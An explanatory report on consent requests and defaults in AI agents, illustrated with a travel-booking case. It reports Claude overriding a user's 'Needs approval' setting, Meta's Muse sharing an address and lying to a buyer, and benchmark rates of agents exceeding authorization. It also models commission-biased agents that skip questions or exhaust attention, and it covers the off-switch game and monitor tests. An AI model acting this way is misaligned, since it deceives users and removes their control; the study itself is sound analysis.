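# How AI Agents Ask for Consent and Set Defaults: Manipulation and Fairness

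## How AI agents ask for consent and set defaults

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person by operating software, websites or accounts. It combines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with ordinary tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as language models combined with non-AI components that call external tools. The company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. A provider may have its own interests in what the user chooses. For example, it may earn a commission on one hotel but not another.

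A consent request is a point in a task where the agent stops and asks the user to permit, refuse or choose something. An approval prompt is a consent request about one specific action, which the user usually answers with allow or deny. In a typical approval prompt from Claude for Chrome, a browser extension made by the AI company Anthropic, the user can allow the single action, allow all further actions on that website, or decline. Even if the user allows all further actions, the extension asks again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorization.

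A default is what happens, or which option is selected, if the user does nothing. Settings and individual questions both have defaults. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent, the default for websites is "Always ask", according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. A user who wants fewer interruptions has to change the setting, and OpenAI discourages the loosest option, "Always allow".

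Defaults are part of choice architecture, the way options are ordered, described and preselected. Even a simple list of hotels involves choice architecture, because one hotel has to come first. A nudge is a feature of that architecture that makes people more likely to choose one option while leaving the others open. Nudges can help the person who receives them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. The same prompt less clearly serves the person if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on customers' behaviour.

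A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make, to someone else's benefit. A familiar example is a bright "accept" button beside a grey "reject" link. The same techniques can steer people towards either option. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) used them to push people towards the privacy-friendly option and called the result "bright patterns".

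### A trip to book

Suppose a traveller types, "Book me three nights in Lisbon for the conference in May, nothing too expensive." The assistant can access the traveller's email, calendar and payment card. It has to choose a flight and a hotel, may add travel insurance, and will have to give passport data to at least one company. Its provider earns a commission on the insurance and on some of the hotels.

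*Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) reported in September that Booking.com has an agent called Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. About two weeks later, *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo, based in Seattle* (Bishop, 2026) reported on Vayo, a second agent from the same group, with a planned investment of $100 million. The group therefore sells travel and also supplies the agents that choose it. This is a structural conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that either agent steers users. Vayo also books through the rival Expedia, according to *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia* (Seyfferth, 2026), so its choices extend beyond the group's own sites, but this does not show which offers a user sees first.

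The traveller's request is too vague to book from. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-software company Travelport, says in Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, part of a sponsored series, that an assistant given a loose request must still produce an itinerary with exact dates, times and conditions. Even "within company policy" doesn't specify whose policy applies. For each missing detail, the agent decides how much say the traveller gets.

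An assistant booking a trip can choose a hotel itself or ask the user first, and a fixed rule for all users rarely gets this choice right. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that blocks passport data from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service, and it would overrule a user who never wants the data shared. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of people who work in software, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a traveller may have allowed the assistant to charge a card without asking it to buy insurance.

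AI assistants can differ in when and how often they ask for consent. A travel assistant could raise insurance at the start, while the traveller is still weighing costs, or on the last screen, with the fare about to expire. It could ask about flight, hotel and insurance separately or put all of them under one button. Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, favours the single button. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he imagined an agent warning a traveller that a flight to Aspen would probably not get there and suggesting another way. One "yes" would then rebook the trip, refund the cancelled leg and order a rental car. This would help a stranded passenger, but it would also mean agreeing to several transactions at once, each with its own price and terms.

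An AI assistant chooses what to ask and how to word it. When it books a trip, "Shall I protect your trip for €29?" and "Do you want insurance? Your card may already cover cancellation" offer the same policy but encourage different answers. The assistant also rejects hundreds of hotels before showing the traveller three, and it chooses their order and the reasons it gives for them.

**What happens if there is no answer.** The traveller boards a plane and goes offline before answering the assistant's question. The assistant can wait and perhaps lose the fare, book without insurance, or book with it. OpenAI's 2025 agent could ask for the user's feedback and, in some cases, proceed without it, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of agent products. It required user input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. OpenAI has since replaced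 the product with ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live trial in November 2026 in which Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms had an agent find, book and pay for an airline ticket. The user approved the exact booking and price before payment, and Mastercard's software tied that approval to the transaction. If the two had differed, the payment would not have gone through, and any later purchase would have needed a new approval. This check can stop an agent from paying for the wrong ticket, but not from showing the traveller only the fares with the best commission, because the approval and the payment would still match.

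### What agents inherit and what is new

People have answered consent requests from software for years, mostly in cookie banners, which ask permission to track a website's visitors, and in phone prompts, which ask whether an app may use the camera or location. Cookie banners have a poor record. The research review *SoK* (2023) reports that removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points, more than any other design change. Yet in the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues, with 228 participants, most people agreed to every request whether or not the banner contained a dark pattern. The two findings do not fit together neatly, since the first suggests that consent depends on where a button is placed and the second that people consent whatever the design. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) concludes from earlier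 user studies that people may recognise a dark pattern and still be unable to resist it.

Several of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed offer a fixed menu modeled on phone permissions, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Users also bring their habits from phones, including a tendency to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

Both older forms also treat consent as a single event. A person permits a service to do something for a stated purpose, and the process ends when the service has done it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that this model does not work when a task has many steps and some of them fail. In their example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant keeps the address. In the Lisbon case, a hotel could similarly keep passport data for a guest who never stays there.

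Agents differ from banners and phone prompts in four further ways.

When an AI agent asks for consent, it is usually asking about work it will do itself. On a phone, the operating system, rather than the app, displays the request and makes the app wait for the user's answer. A website asks on its own behalf, but visitors can see that it does. An agent asks as the user's helper, and the user gets much of their information about the task from it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation, review requests for confirmation there, and check the result and its sources before relying on it. A traveller who wanted to know which hotels the agent had passed over would have to ask the agent or repeat the search.

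The travel assistant also has far more information about the user than a cookie banner does, because it has access to the user's mailbox. OpenAI's permission levels for apps connected to ChatGPT include one that lets it read their contents without asking each time. Read access is enough to learn that the traveller's father is ill and that the traveller is thinking about cancelling. That knowledge can produce a better question about insurance or a more effective sales pitch. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent tuned very closely to one person can become a means of manipulating that person.

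An agent can write a new consent request each time. The same assistant may word a question differently for two travellers with the same itinerary, or for one traveller on two different days, so nobody can judge the practice from a single example. A consent banner is easier to check because millions of visitors see the same few versions, and a regulator can take a screenshot.

Finally, the agent can decide not to ask. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set a permission in Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft anyway, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. A draft does little harm, and a user who has just requested an email may be glad to skip the extra click, but anyone who chose that setting had reason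 to expect a question. Users could rule out such inferences only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool.

### The two questions

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person's decision, though philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details. The traveller who pressed "yes" to the insurance formally consented but may still have been manipulated, depending on how the "yes" came about and who influenced it. Jenkins and colleagues count advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among the parties that can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives, without attacking the agent or breaking any law. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) warn in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that an agent may be good at its job and still serve its provider's commercial goals over the user's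 interests.

AI agents can treat some users worse than others without anyone intending it. An assistant that adapts to its user might give a full comparison of insurance policies to a traveller who asks sharp questions, but just ask "shall I go ahead?" when a traveller always agrees. The second traveller then buys more insurance. Jenkins and colleagues describe a financial agent, built to maximise efficiency, that treats wealthy and economically vulnerable users differently because its optimisation criteria favour profitability.

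An obvious remedy is to make the agent always ask. *Senseful Consense*-style banners aside, the evidence from agents themselves is discouraging.

*Senseful Consense* (2026) works towards writing cookie banners in plain language, and cites a survey in which 76% of about 1,000 internet users said that banners annoyed them. Plainer wording may make banners less annoying, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them. When the agent asked, they approved many actions outside their original requests. The agent also chooses the wording and timing of each extra question. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the analytics company Stormly, says in ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*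 that a consent popup at every intermediate step "would make agents almost pointless".

An AI agent that books travel without ever asking still chooses the hotel, decides whether to add insurance and sends off the passport number, and the traveller finds out afterwards, if at all. If a commercial preference is built into those choices, the traveller gets no prompt at which to object. The agent would also guess wrong more often for users whose needs differ from its assumptions. Most people don't seem to want an agent that never asks. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before and found them more willing to delegate travel than health matters. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say.

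Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, but they say the threshold for asking is an open question.

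## Deciding whether to ask

An agent often reaches a step that the user's instructions don't cover. It can go ahead, or it can stop and ask. Going ahead does harm only if the user would have objected. Call the chance of an objection p, and the user's loss if the agent acts anyway L. Acting without asking then costs the user p × L on average. Asking prevents that loss, as long as the user answers correctly, but it always takes some time and attention, which has a cost c. So the agent should ask when

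p × L > c

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip is about to add the €29 insurance policy and estimates a 10% chance that the traveller would object. An unwanted policy would mean a loss of about €40, counting the premium and the trouble of cancelling it, while reading and answering a question takes attention worth about €2. The expected loss from buying without asking is €4, which is more than €2, so the agent should ask. If the chance of an objection were below 5%, it should just buy the policy. For some choices, such as between two nearly identical aisle seats, the agent should never ask, because even a traveller certain to object would be bothered less by the wrong seat than by the question.

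This way of deciding goes back to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), about interfaces in which either the user or the program can take the lead. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then compared doing nothing, asking and acting by their expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

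The option of doing nothing also affects the insurance decision. Suppose the policy is worth €10 to a traveller who wants it. If the chance of objection is 80%, asking has only a 20% chance of leading to a purchase, so it is worth €2 on average, which is no more than the question costs. The agent should therefore buy without asking when the chance of objection is below 5%, ask when it is between 5% and 80%, and drop the idea when it is above 80%.

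In Horvitz's account, these thresholds change with the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs a higher probability that the user wants the action before it acts. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds.

Decision theorists call the benefit of asking the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents built on language models. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, simulates the answers to several questions, and asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18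 of 20 conditions.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a simpler rule that scored questions by how much they would reduce the agent's uncertainty, rather than by how much they would improve the result. In the terms used here, the rule included p but not L. A judge rated the value of its questions at 65.3, compared with 73.1 for an agent limited to two interruptions.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent does better by leaving a decision to a person. Its example is a robot with an off switch, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any agent that can defer to a human.

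The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The human knows how good or bad the action would be, while the robot has only probabilities. Both want the best result for the human.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, an informed human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting gains 6 over acting, which is again p × L (0.3 × 20).

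Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human decides rationally, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, but a robot that is already certain gains nothing from the human's answer.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Following Wängberg and colleagues, suppose the human gets one decision in ten wrong, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions now contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 and wrongly approved bad ones subtract 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6, so waiting is worth 5.7. Waiting remains better than acting without asking until the human is wrong about 46% of the time. If the human approves everything, the value falls to 1, the same as acting without asking, so asking an inattentive person can add nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues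 give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

The case for asking also weakens when asking itself reduces the payoff. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if that reduction is less than 6. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

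People judge a single step more reliably than a long plan, so an agent can reduce mistakes by asking about each small step, but it then has to ask far more often. The single "yes" that Booking's Fogel imagined for a disrupted trip would mean fewer questions but more room for mistakes.

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and proves that an agent may then have reason to act without deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. An AI travel agent that has read a cancellation notice the traveller hasn't seen might be in that position, though it could usually tell the traveller.

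The agent's probabilities may also be wrong. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reply in which Ryan Carey shows that the reassuring results depend on a system without such errors. Freedman and Gleave give the example of an assistant so convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream that a plain request for chocolate doesn't change its estimate. An agent that wrongly puts p near zero won't ask when it should.

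### How a commission changes the rule

So far the agent has counted only the user's gains and losses. Now suppose the provider earns a commission b on the insurance and loses it if the traveller objects. If the agent buys without asking, the provider keeps b for certain. If it asks, there is a chance p that the traveller refuses and the commission disappears. An agent that counts the commission treats p × b as an extra cost of asking. It asks only when p × L > c + p × b, or

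p × (L − b) > c

With p = 0.1, L = €40 and c = €2, an honest agent compares 0.1 × €40 = €4 with €2 and asks about the insurance. With a commission of €25, the tilted agent compares 0.1 × (€40 − €25) = €1.50 with €2 and buys the policy without asking. It stops asking once the commission reaches €20. If the commission is as large as the traveller's loss, the agent never asks, however likely an objection is and even if asking is free.

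Among 100 such travellers, ten would have objected. Not asking costs those ten €400 in total and spares the whole group interruptions worth €200, so the travellers are €200 worse off overall. The provider keeps an extra €250. The other 90 get a policy they wanted without having to answer a question, so most customers would have no reason to complain.

Even without an instruction to deceive anyone, the agent won't ask the traveller if it gives the provider's revenue the same weight as the traveller's money. A provider could also keep the agent from asking by valuing a moment of the traveller's attention at €5, or by setting the estimated chance of an objection at 4%. Either of these two choices would look like a wish not to bother people.

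A commission can also lead an agent to ask extra questions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a traveller would refuse the insurance. An honest agent doesn't offer it, because a 10% chance of a €10 benefit is worth €1, less than the €2 cost of interrupting. An agent that adds its €25 commission to the benefit calculates a 10% chance of €35, or €3.50, and makes the offer. The same agent can therefore stay silent with travellers who will probably accept and question those who probably won't, so counting its questions would not show whether it is fair.

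The off-switch game assumes this problem doesn't exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot differs from an employee mainly because an employee's interests may conflict with the employer's, while the robot has no built-in conflict. A commission creates such a conflict, and conflict-of-interest rules try to remove it or have it disclosed.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI system whose goals can differ from its user's and for which communicating with the user takes effort. The goals need not involve money. In one example, developers reward the system for advice that seems helpful at the time, and a rational user gains nothing from the advice even though it is all accurate. However, the model assumes that the user can veto any action that matters, which is not the case when an AI travel agent buys insurance without asking.

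### Error, inferred permission and self-interest

An agent may act without asking for at least three reasons, all of which leave the same record of an action with no question before it. The agent may have made an error, such as misreading the request or underestimating the harm. It may have inferred permission from something the user said or did. Or, like the tilted agent, it may have skipped the question because the provider stood to gain, which is self-interested silence. Better estimates would help with errors, and clearer limits on what an instruction covers would help with inferred permission, but neither would prevent self-interested silence.

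The 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed differ widely in how much they infer. Five take no rules from the user and predict permissions from the request and its context. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and three ask the user to judge actions as they come up. Only six of the 21 clearly allow users to change or withdraw a permission later.

Most of the systems that define a threat guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. Only one treats the provider as a possible adversary, and the threat it addresses is private data reaching the provider's servers. None of the threats in the survey involves an agent that avoids asking the user in order to earn a commission.

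The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried tended to ask very often or to leave users little control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required users to approve every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, users could switch automatic review on or off, but only for all of a session's tools at once.

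Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's unapproved email draft, made under the "Needs approval" setting, at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They concluded that Claude sometimes has a language model approve actions under that setting without telling the user. The repetition makes a random slip unlikely, and Claude's explanation that it had inferred permission fits the behaviour. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and the researchers could not inspect the software behind it. Their method can show that an agent ignored a setting, but not why. The provider also has no obvious financial motive, such as protecting a commission, when the action is drafting an email.

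Claude was arguably right by the p × L rule, since both p and L were small. But the user had already chosen a different rule: to be asked even when an objection is unlikely. Unlike LookOut, which used the thresholds its users set, Claude replaced the user's setting with its own judgement.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model that records what the agent believes about the user separately from what the user has authorized. Asking a question can update both records, but only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change the authorization, so being 99% sure that the user would say yes doesn't authorize the agent to act.

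An agent that applied this to every detail would be like the robot that asks about mugs. Any request implies some permissions. For example, a traveller who says "book me a flight" has agreed to pay for one. It is harder to decide how far that permission extends.

A Toronto man's keyboard sale shows how unclear this can be. In September 2026, technology reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of a Guardian investigation, Muse agreed a price with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers.

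Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. A pickup address is of little use unless a buyer eventually gets it, so inferring permission to share it isn't absurd. Inviting someone over without telling the seller is much harder to defend. The case also exposes a gap in the rule, because L covers only the user's loss and not that of the buyer, who waited outside for 20 minutes with his wife and daughter.

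### How often agents exceed their authorization

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take unauthorized actions. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and office work. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorize. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

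The test environment doesn't block the unauthorized action, so the agent has to hold back by itself. A simulated user replies only when the agent asks, and refuses anything outside the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97 of them.

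The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and deliberately placed a temptation in each one. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized, but this is too strong for everyday use because the figure comes from difficult situations.

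The benchmark also roughly tests whether agents weigh the possible loss. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. An agent following the p × L rule should be more careful when L is higher. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where this would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when direct harm was possible.

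Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also never gets tired or approves something by mistake, so it behaves like the ideal human in the off-switch game.

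In 68.4% of the 313 runs where the agent both acted without authorization and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorized action. By then the user could complain about the action or try to undo it, but it was too late to consent.

The benchmark detects overstepping regardless of cause, but its task designs suggest some possible causes. Some tasks have instructions that are vague about how far the agent may go, and some include an old instruction that still seems to apply. Both can lead the agent to infer permission. Other tasks bury an important limit in a lot of material, which makes an error more likely. In matched pairs, ordinary pressures like these led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the task (17.6%).

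None of this detects whether an agent fails to ask because its provider profits from the silence. Zhang and colleagues assume a well-meaning agent, and their tasks don't vary what its provider stands to earn. A test for this would change only the commission and keep the traveller, the policy and the price the same. With the figures used above, an honest agent would ask about the insurance every time, while one biased towards its provider would stop asking once the commission reached €20.

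## Choosing when and how often to ask

The threshold rule assumes that users answer questions correctly. In practice, their answers depend on how many questions they have already been asked, how rushed they are and how much trouble saying no would cause, all of which the agent influences by choosing when to ask.

### How repetition wears down attention

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention after many similar approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem in Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked programmers before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

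A high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a prompt that users should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a study environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt didn't run the dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

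Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's automated check, which uses a language model to review actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the check alone would still have missed 11%.

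Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session about 83% of them approved the dangerous command. They may have been used to clicking "yes" in their own work, or cared little about what happened to a test machine. Fatigue may not explain all of the later decline either. Testers who clicked through without reading would probably have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the command at random.

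The test environment let the researchers plant a danger without anyone losing data, and compare people with software on identical commands. It can't measure how often people catch dangerous commands in their own projects. Programmers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a prompt, and know better which commands belong in the project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer with a deadline. The figure for people's own projects could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

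Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This is consistent with the experiment, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures while announcing that the automated check would become the default.

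In the survey of programmers for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' behaviour.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for a single permission, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, while a permission prompt may show only a line of code. The higher rejection rate shows that users are willing to push back on plans. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

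Asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily restore their attention either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One of the seven was adding $12 travel insurance. Of the people who had to decide on all 18 actions, 35% approved the insurance, compared with 50% of those who saw only the ten actions an automated reviewer passed on to them and 61% of those who had written a standing rule telling the agent to ask before spending money.

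In this experiment, the people who got the most prompts were the most careful. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the money wasn't real. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study can't explain the result. Perhaps a prompt seems safer when the user believes a filter has already removed the bad ones.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Let q be the chance that a user who would object to an action notices the problem when asked, and refuses. A question now prevents a loss only if there is something to object to and the user notices it. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when

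p × q × L > c

For the Lisbon traveller's insurance, p was 10%, L was €40 and c was €2. Since p × L is €4, the question is worth asking only if q is above 50%. If travellers noticed problems as rarely as the testers did early in their sessions (q = 17%), asking would be worthwhile only for losses above about €118. At the testers' late-session rate of 5%, the loss would have to exceed €400.

A low q doesn't make it safe to act without asking, because the traveller still faces the expected loss of €4, which the question no longer prevents. The agent could instead leave the insurance out, choose a policy that the traveller can cancel, or ask in a way that people notice. A provider that cites its users' inattention as a reason to stop asking ignores these alternatives.

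Each question can also lower q for the questions that follow. Suppose a trivial question about seats makes the traveller one percentage point less likely to notice a problem with a €2,000 non-refundable flight. If there is a 10% chance of such a problem, the seat question adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €2, which doubles its total cost.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models attention as a limited budget of this kind. In the simulation, an automated guard decides which of a coding agent's 125 actions to pass to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a fixed capacity. Each further review then lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

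When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent only 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking more questions can therefore make an agent less safe, if people tire in roughly this way. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not test human reviewers. The model also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but the testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

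### Using up attention on purpose

A travel agent could exploit this by asking about the seat, the meal, the luggage tag and the calendar entry before it asks about insurance. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers would refuse the policy if they read the offer properly. If the agent asks about insurance first and q is 80%, 48 travellers refuse and 52 buy. If it asks after a dozen trivial questions and q has fallen to 20%, 12 refuse and 88 buy. At a commission of €25 per policy, the provider earns €900 more by asking later.

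An agent that tires its users with other questions before asking about insurance has 88 recorded approvals, unlike an agent that skips the insurance question. Each of the earlier questions also looks considerate.

An agent can also repeat a question after each "no" and accept the first "yes" as final. If a traveller has a 20% chance of giving in each time, regardless of earlier answers, the agent will get a "yes" within five requests 67% of the time.

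Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides a harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeds 40% of the time against a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never against a guard that sends 26%.

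No published study appears to have documented a deployed agent wearing down its own user to sell something. This would be hard to prove from a single conversation, since payment and insurance naturally come near the end of a booking. The test suggested earlier, which varies only the commission, would show whether a higher commission makes the agent ask about insurance later.

### Present bias

The time of asking can change even a fully attentive user's answer. One reason is present bias, the tendency to give more weight to what happens now than to what happens later. Suppose an agent offers a traveller a seat upgrade. The comfort is worth 10 to the traveller, and paying for it next month is a loss of 14, so the upgrade would leave the traveller worse off by 4.

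Now suppose this traveller counts everything in the future at 0.6 of its value. At the gate, the comfort is immediate but the bill is not, so the upgrade seems to be worth

10 − 0.6 × 14 = 10 − 8.4 = 1.6

and the traveller accepts. If the agent asks a day earlier, the comfort and the bill both lie in the future. The upgrade then seems to be worth

0.6 × (10 − 14) = 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4

and the traveller refuses. The seat, the price and the person are the same in both cases.

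If an upgrade costs 14, the timing of the offer affects the traveller's decision only when the upgrade is worth between 8.4 and 14 to them. At either time, they refuse upgrades worth less than that and accept upgrades worth more. An agent that wanted to sell as many upgrades as possible would wait until the gate to offer those within the range.

The pattern reverses for chores such as comparing insurance policies, which takes effort now and saves money later. If the effort counts as 10 and the saving as 14, the traveller would agree a day ahead to compare policies, because 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4. If the agent asks, "Compare policies now?", the traveller puts it off, because (0.6 × 14) − 10 = −1.6. An agent could therefore discourage comparison by offering it only when the work would start immediately.

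This can happen even when no one intends to exploit the user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will move it out of reach. A host who judges by the guest's behaviour would refill the bowl. Similarly, an agent that learns from the upgrades a traveller accepts at the gate would offer more upgrades there, even if it earned no commission.

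Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's patient, forward-looking preferences as the real ones. That works well for the chips but less well for some other changes of mind. A traveller who refused the upgrade yesterday may accept it today because of a sore back, and the later answer is then better informed. Their paper also presents a mathematical model of media use, so it doesn't measure how often present bias changes people's answers to agents.

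### Time pressure and effort already spent

A consent request can come late in a task and leave little time to answer, as with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) examines a feature that let people agree aloud to share personal data with outside apps. In Amazon's own example, a user opens a ride-hailing app and names a destination before hearing that the app needs their name, location and phone number. Alexa waits eight seconds for an answer before it asks again.

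Seymour and colleagues argue that the eight-second window rushes people, and that the position of the request adds to the pressure because saying no will most likely end the conversation, and the user would have to start again with another app. Users could give consent by voice but could not withdraw it that way.

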